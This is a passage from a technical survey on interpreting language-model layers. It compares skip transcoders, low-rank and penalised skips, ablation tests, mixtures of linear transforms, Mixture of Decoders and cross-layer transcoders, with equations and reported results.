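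One of their cases shows how reading a skip by itself can mislead. The largest positive weights into a latent for line breaks came from token positions, which suggested that the latent depended on where in the text a token was. But position information also reached the latent through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, and the two paths together gave a nearly constant value. A skip can cancel against the residual path in the same way. The weight to read is therefore the total, $e_t \cdot (I + W_{\text{skip}})\,d_s$, with the skip's part shown separately.

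Turner and colleagues also scored each weight by how much it changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But about half of a random sample of weights still had a positive average effect on performance, so filtering left tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model. Their model had no skip or normalisation, and adding either would make the task harder.

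A cheaper filter uses data on which latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a factor that depends on the activations $f_s$ and $f_t$:

$$w_{s \to t}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}$$

This removes connections between latents that never occur together, and it would also work for skip weights. *Circuit Insights* objects that the adjusted weights can differ a lot from the originals and depend on the dataset, so they no longer describe the transcoder's weights alone. That may be acceptable for a skip. No group that has released or tested skip transcoders reports a pairwise analysis of the skip, with or without a filter.

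### Restricting the skip

Researchers could also make the skip easier to read by giving it less freedom during training. One option is to limit its rank by building it from two narrow matrices:

$$W_{\text{skip}} = PQ, \qquad P \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad Q \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

A skip of rank $r$ depends on only $r$ directions of the input. With $r = 32$ in Gemma 2 2B, it has about 147,000 parameters instead of 5.3 million, and an analyst could examine all 32 channels by hand. However, a transcoder with $k$ active latents could then respond to small input changes in at most $r + k$ independent directions, so a low-rank skip loses some of the benefit that motivated the design. This loss should depend on the layer, and would be almost zero for a layer whose linear part is close to rank 1.

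Researchers could add a penalty $\mu\sum_i \sigma_i$ on the singular values instead of setting the rank in advance. If the inputs have equal variance in all directions and the latents stay fixed, the penalty lowers each singular value by $\mu/2$ and sets those below $\mu/2$ to zero. With $\mu = 0.4$, singular values of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1.8, 0.3 and 0. This removes weak channels but also weakens the strong ones, just as an L1 penalty shrinks latent activations. Fine-tuning the remaining channels without the penalty could correct this shrinkage.

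A penalty would also change the argument from the start of this section. If $B$ were added to the layer, the skip would no longer absorb all of it, so some of $B$ would show up in the latents. A search turned up no published transcoders with low-rank skips, and neither Paulo and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues penalise the skip in their training objectives.

Fixing the skip before training the latents would address the problem that the layer's computation can be divided between them in more than one way. An obvious choice is the matrix of the best affine map, which depends only on the layer and the data. The skip would then be the same at every sparsity level, and two research groups with the same data would get the same matrix. However, the latents may have to undo part of what the skip does, as in the ReLU example, where the best linear fit doubled the number of latents.

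Researchers could also reverse the order by training a plain transcoder, freezing it, and fitting a linear map to its remaining error. The latents would then represent as much of the layer as they can, and the skip would capture only the linear part of that error. This should give the fullest list of latents, but it brings back the ones that only copy or rotate. Neither group reports training with a skip fixed in advance or fitted afterwards. A fixed matrix also still needs interpreting.

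### Removing one part at a time

Before interpreting a skip, an analyst can check how much the transcoder depends on it. The basic test compares three versions of the transcoder: the full one, one with the latents' contribution held at its average, and one with the skip's contribution held at its average. Holding a part at its average is fairer than setting it to zero, because zeroing also removes a constant, which the test would then count as missing computation.

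The shares of variance don't generally add up. If $s$ and $g$ are the contributions of the skip and the latents, measured from their averages, and $R^2$ is the share of the layer's variance that each version explains, then

$$R^2_{\text{both}} = R^2_{\text{skip}} + R^2_{\text{latents}} - \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[s \cdot g]}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

Suppose a layer copies a feature on all tokens except those in computer code, which make up 20% of the text. Suppose also that the feature's strength varies around zero in the same way in code as in ordinary text. A skip transcoder can use the skip to copy the feature on every token and use latents to cancel the copy on code. It can also set the skip to zero and use latents to copy the feature on ordinary text.

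| Version | Skip copies, latents cancel on code | Latents copy on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Skip alone | 75% | 0% |
| Latents alone | −25% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Both transcoders are exact, but the ablations give opposite impressions of how much the skip matters. In the first, the latents alone do worse than a constant because they cancel skip output that the ablation has removed. The ablation measures how a particular transcoder divides the computation between the skip and the latents. To learn about the layer, an analyst should also report results for the best affine map, which would explain 80% of the variance here, and for a plain transcoder trained separately at the same L0.

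The same versions can be run inside the language model. If $L_{\text{mean}}$ is the loss with the MLP output held at its average, $L_{\text{skip}}$ the loss with the skip alone and $L_{\text{orig}}$ the original loss, the share of the layer's effect that the skip preserves is

$$\frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{skip}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

A skip can explain more variance without improving the predictions, as it did for the pruned neurons in Shabalin and Piotrowski's work, so analysts need to measure both.

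No published study appears to report these ablations for a trained skip transcoder. The closest is the all-inactive baseline that Paulo and Belrose used to judge explanations. Whipp's regressions set an upper limit on the variance a skip alone can explain, since it can't explain more than the best affine map on the same data. There is no such limit for the loss.

Averages over ordinary text could also miss a skip that matters a lot for one task. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a more targeted test on addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where layer 18 writes its results into a small set of output directions. When they removed what neuron-like latents contributed to those directions, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. An analyst could instead remove only a skip's contribution to the same directions. If accuracy fell as far, the model's answers would depend on a computation that a list of latents doesn't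 include.

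## How do other designs represent the linear part of a layer?

A skip matrix applies the same linear map to every token, and the matrix alone doesn't show which parts of the map matter for which text. Other designs divide the linear computation among many units that people can examine one at a time. Some turn individual linear maps on or off for each token. Cross-layer transcoders instead give each latent its own decoders, which store its linear effects on later layers.

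### Linear maps that switch on and off

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replaced an MLP layer with a mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. Jack Lindsey was also the first author of the study that compared attribution graphs with and without skips. A MOLT computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

Each transform has a gate that opens when the input's component along the direction $e_t$ exceeds a threshold $b_t$. While the gate is open, the transform applies the matrix $U_tV_t$ to the whole input. $U_t$ and $V_t$ are narrow matrices, so their product has a low rank $r_t$. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on each gate's activation multiplied by the size of $U_tV_t$.

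A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, but what a transform writes depends on the rest of the input. With rank 1, a transform reduces to

$$\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,(v \cdot x)\,u$$

which is the form of a neuron in a gated MLP layer. A transform of rank 32 amounts to 32 such neurons behind a single gate.

The equation can also represent a low-rank skip. If $\phi$ is ReLU, $e_t$ is zero and $b_t$ is −1, the gate always has the value 1 and the transform acts on every token. Unlike the matrix in a skip transcoder, this transform counts towards L0 and adds to the sparsity penalty. The other transforms let the linear map change from one token to the next, which a skip can't do. In the earlier example of a layer that applies one matrix to prose and another to code, a MOLT could use a separate group of transforms for each.

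Transcoders break up geometric structures in addition problems, and Lindsey and colleagues wanted a replacement that keeps such structures intact. One transform that acts on a whole structure might handle many cases that need separate latents in a transcoder.

Their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, came from mixing ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each rank had about the same total number of parameters. A transform of rank $r$ has about as many parameters as $r$ latents, so the average transform in this mix has about as many as 83 latents.

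### How well the mixtures fit

On the middle layer of Haiku, MOLTs had significantly lower squared error than plain transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. The smallest MOLTs also beat transcoders that had 32 times as many parameters and were trained for 32 times as many steps, which takes 1,024 times as much compute. The largest of these transcoders had about 10 million latents. The transcoders' error had almost stopped falling with scale, although Lindsey and colleagues say that poor tuning might be the reason.

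Comparing the two designs at equal L0 favours the MOLT, because a transform of rank 512 adds only one to L0. Ten active transforms of average rank use about as many weights as 830 active latents. The true equivalent is probably more than 830 latents, since high-rank transforms tend to be active more often. A wider transcoder has more latents, but at a fixed L0 its response to small input changes is limited to the same rank. This may be why so much extra compute did not help it match the MOLT.

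The published comparison is with plain transcoders. It therefore doesn't show how much of the gap a single always-on matrix would have closed.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared Jacobians, using the 18-layer research model from *Circuit Tracing* instead of Haiku. At the same L0, the MOLTs' Jacobians had a substantially higher cosine similarity to the real layer's than the transcoders' did. Agreement got worse as the transcoders grew, while the MOLTs stayed more stable. With ReLU gates, the Jacobian of a MOLT is

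$$J_{\text{MOLT}}(x) = \sum_{t \in S} U_t\big(a_tV_t + V_tx\,e_t^{\top}\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of open gates and $a_t$ is the value of gate $t$. The second term in the brackets appears because a change in the input also changes how far the gate is open. Each transform contributes at most rank $r_t$, so a few open gates can produce a response in hundreds or thousands of directions. A higher limit on the rank makes better agreement possible but does not guarantee it, which is why the measurement matters.

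### What people can label in a MOLT

The gates are about as easy to interpret as latents. An analyst can collect the passages on which a gate opens and describe them. Lindsey and colleagues found one high-rank transform for full stops and another for Spanish text. From such descriptions, the analyst learns when a transform acts but not what its matrix does.

To study the matrices, they trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of latents that each transform connects most strongly. The results were hard to interpret, probably because of interference weights, which also cause problems when a skip matrix is read between pairs of latents.

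They had more success with attribution graphs for single prompts, where they annotated each edge with the transforms that carried it. If we hold the gates at their values on the prompt, transform $t$ contributes

$$f_i\,a_t\;e_j^{\top}\,U_tV_t\,d_i$$

to the edge from SAE latent $i$ to SAE latent $j$. A skip would give one number for the whole linear effect, while a MOLT divides it among transforms whose gates people can describe.

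The labels do not always add much information. In one graph, a latent for France contributed to a latent for Paris through a transform for France, so the transform's label repeated the first latent's. Many other edges passed through transforms for common words such as "is". Holding the gates fixed also leaves out why they opened, just as freezing attention patterns leaves out why a model attended to a particular token. Lindsey and colleagues call the work preliminary and do not yet consider MOLTs strictly better than transcoders.

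### Full-rank transforms that share parameters

Independent full-rank transforms would be far too large. For one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, 86,000 of them would need 2.16 trillion parameters. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, avoid this by sharing most of the parameters. Their Mixture of Decoders (MxD) first computes a dense layer of hidden units and then applies a few transforms to them:

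$$z = \phi(Ex), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_n a_n W_n z, \qquad W_n = \text{diag}(c_n)\,D$$

TopK leaves only $k$ of the coefficients $a_n$ active. All the transforms share the matrix $D$, and each has its own vector $c_n$ that rescales the rows of $D$. This rescaling doesn't change the rank as long as $c_n$ contains no zeros. In the trained models, the transforms' average rank was 99% of the maximum.

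Full rank doesn't mean that the transforms are free to differ in every way. In Llama 3.2 3B, each $W_n$ has about 25 million entries, but only 3,072 numbers distinguish it from the others. The equation can be rearranged to make this clearer:

$$\hat{y} = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot Dz$$

An MxD is a dense MLP layer whose outputs are multiplied, entry by entry, by a sparse sum of learned vectors. Its transforms are linear in the hidden units $z$, but $z$ is a nonlinear function of the input. So an MxD does not separate the linear and nonlinear parts of a layer, which a skip transcoder is designed to do.

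Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers on four language models. They matched the parameter counts of the MxDs and plain transcoders, but the skip transcoders had slightly more parameters.

| Language model | Plain transcoder: latents | MxD: transforms | Parameters, plain transcoder and MxD | Parameters, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 21,490 | 37.7 million | 38.4 million |
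| Pythia-410M | 32,768 | 28,658 | 67.1 million | 68.2 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65,536 | 57,330 | 268 million | 273 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98,304 | 86,015 | 604 million | 614 million |

Each language model had a lower loss when an MxD replaced the MLP layer than when either kind of transcoder did, at every sparsity level tested. The loss with MxDs also hardly depended on how many transforms were active. At the sparsest settings, the MxDs' normalised squared error was up to ten times lower than that of plain transcoders.

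They also had the altered models continue short prompts and compared the text with the original model's. In the eight examples they print for Pythia-410M, the excerpt from the model with an MxD matches the original's in seven. The excerpts from the models with a plain or skip transcoder match exactly in three or fewer.

### Why an MxD fits so well

The dense hidden layer could account for much of this accuracy. In these experiments it has the same width and activation function as the original MLP, so an MxD could copy the MLP's weights into $E$ and $D$. If every entry of the rescaling vector then stayed at 1, the error would be zero and the sparse part would explain nothing, as in an SAE with an identity skip.

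The trained MxDs don't go that far, but they show signs of relying on the dense layer. On Llama 3.2 3B, which has gated MLP layers, an MxD with a gated hidden layer had almost ten times lower error than one with an ungated layer. On the other language models, GELU hidden units reduced the error by up to half compared with ReLU. An MxD evidently does better the more closely its dense part resembles the layer it replaces.

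Oldfield and colleagues also found that MxDs learn a shared transform that is active on every token, leaving the other $k-1$ free to specialise. They compare this transform to the matrix in a skip transcoder. Randomly varying the number of active transforms between 16 and 48 during training, instead of always using 32, mostly prevented the shared transform from forming and hardly changed the error. Even without it, all the transforms still use the shared matrix $D$.

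Another experiment tested whether rank matters by replacing the MxD's transforms with low-rank ones while keeping the number of parameters the same. The loss rose noticeably as the rank fell. The low-rank versions still did far better than transcoders, and they kept the dense hidden units, so full rank can't be the whole reason for the MxD's advantage.

To check interpretability, Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on individual transforms for 34 classification tasks. The MxDs were competitive with transcoders, although slightly worse on average in the ten tasks about surnames. Strengthening single transforms while the model generated text also had similar results to strengthening transcoder latents. Both tests concern the sparse coefficients. The thousands of dense hidden units are unlabeled, like the original MLP's neurons.

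Circuit tracing is harder with an MxD than with a skip transcoder because an effect on the output can pass through every hidden unit, and each unit responds nonlinearly. Researchers could linearise the hidden layer around one prompt, but the map would change from token to token. Oldfield and colleagues did not build attribution graphs, so the evidence for MxDs concerns reconstruction, probing and steering.

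### How a CLT carries features forward

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can carry a feature forward without a separate linear term. If a later layer copies or amplifies what an early latent wrote, that latent's decoder for the later layer can write the copy.

Amplification is probably common. Ameisen and colleagues point out that in many language models the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. Each layer divides its input by the stream's size, so an early feature fades unless later layers strengthen it. When their research model completed the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", plain transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced the chain with latents in layer 1.

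Suppose an early latent writes the direction $v$ once, and each later layer adds 10% of the stream's component along $v$. The latent's decoders for the next three layers are then $0.1v$, $0.11v$ and $0.121v$. In a skip transcoder, the matrix $0.1vv^{\top}$ in each layer makes the same additions, but it amplifies everything along $v$, whatever its source.

With a CLT, an analyst can look up how strongly a latent writes to each later layer. With a skip transcoder, the analyst has to calculate this from the skip matrices. Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. But a CLT latent has only one list of activating passages, which does not explain why it writes one thing in layer 5 and another in layer 20.

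Storing this information separately for each latent takes many parameters. With $m$ latents in each of $L$ layers, the decoders for later layers add

$$\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\,md$$

parameters, compared with $Ld^2$ for one skip matrix per layer. The CLTs for GPT-2 small in the attribution-graph study had 32,768 latents per layer, so these decoders contained about 1.66 billion parameters. Twelve skip matrices have 7.1 million, or 235 times fewer.

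Training a CLT also requires more data transfer between processors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million latents and three times as much data would take about 3,800 hours. They still judge CLTs at least as efficient as single-layer transcoders, because a CLT needs fewer latents to reach a given level of performance.

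CLTs have had the most extensive testing on real models, including the circuit case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, but its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

### Can a linear path bypass a real step?

In the Copenhagen example, the CLT may also have left out a real intermediate step. In the graph from plain transcoders, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced each other. The CLT's graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the CLT misrepresents that model's mechanism.

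The training objective makes such shortcuts cheap. For each latent, Ameisen and colleagues penalise

$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert w_i\rVert\,f_i\big)$$

where $w_i$ joins all of the latent's decoders into one long vector and $c$ is a constant. Four decoders of length 1 give a vector of length 2. Four separate latents with one such decoder each have a total length of 4, and the tanh function usually widens the difference because it levels off. With TopK the extra decoders cost nothing, since only the number of active latents matters.

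The one-week study of CLTs mentioned earlier tested this on a small network built by hand. The network's first layer makes two comparisons, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The CLT reproduced every output without activating any latent in the second layer, so its circuit left out a step known to be in the network. In GPT-2 small, the CLT's first layer had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the idea that early latents take over later computation, but nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2.

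Ameisen and colleagues ran their intervention tests on both designs in a larger model and found no clear disadvantage for CLTs. CLTs and single-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the effects about equally well. Single-layer transcoders predicted the next layer's response with less squared error, but their errors grew slightly faster over several layers. These averages could still hide shortcuts in particular circuits.

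Each skip transcoder trains only on its own layer's output, so training doesn't reward an early latent for doing a later layer's work. But the skip can still bypass a step, because it reads every direction in the residual stream, including features that merely tend to occur together with the one the layer uses.

Suppose feature A is present on 20% of tokens, and an earlier layer computes feature B on half of those. A later layer reads only B and writes C when B is present. Interference adds noise with a variance of 0.05 to the projection onto B, and the real layer removes nearly all of it with a threshold. If $a$ and $\tilde{b}$ are the projections onto A and B, the linear map that best predicts C is

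$$c \approx 0.25a + 0.5\tilde{b}$$

The skip uses A as extra evidence for B. On tokens with A but not B, it writes C at a quarter of full strength on average, although the real layer writes almost nothing. An attribution graph would contain an edge from A to C that doesn't go through B. Without the noise, the best weight on A would be zero.

As in the earlier example with $ab$, a strong sparsity penalty could cause training to produce this linear version instead of a latent with a threshold. A researcher could detect the shortcut by adding A to the stream without B and checking whether the real layer writes any C.
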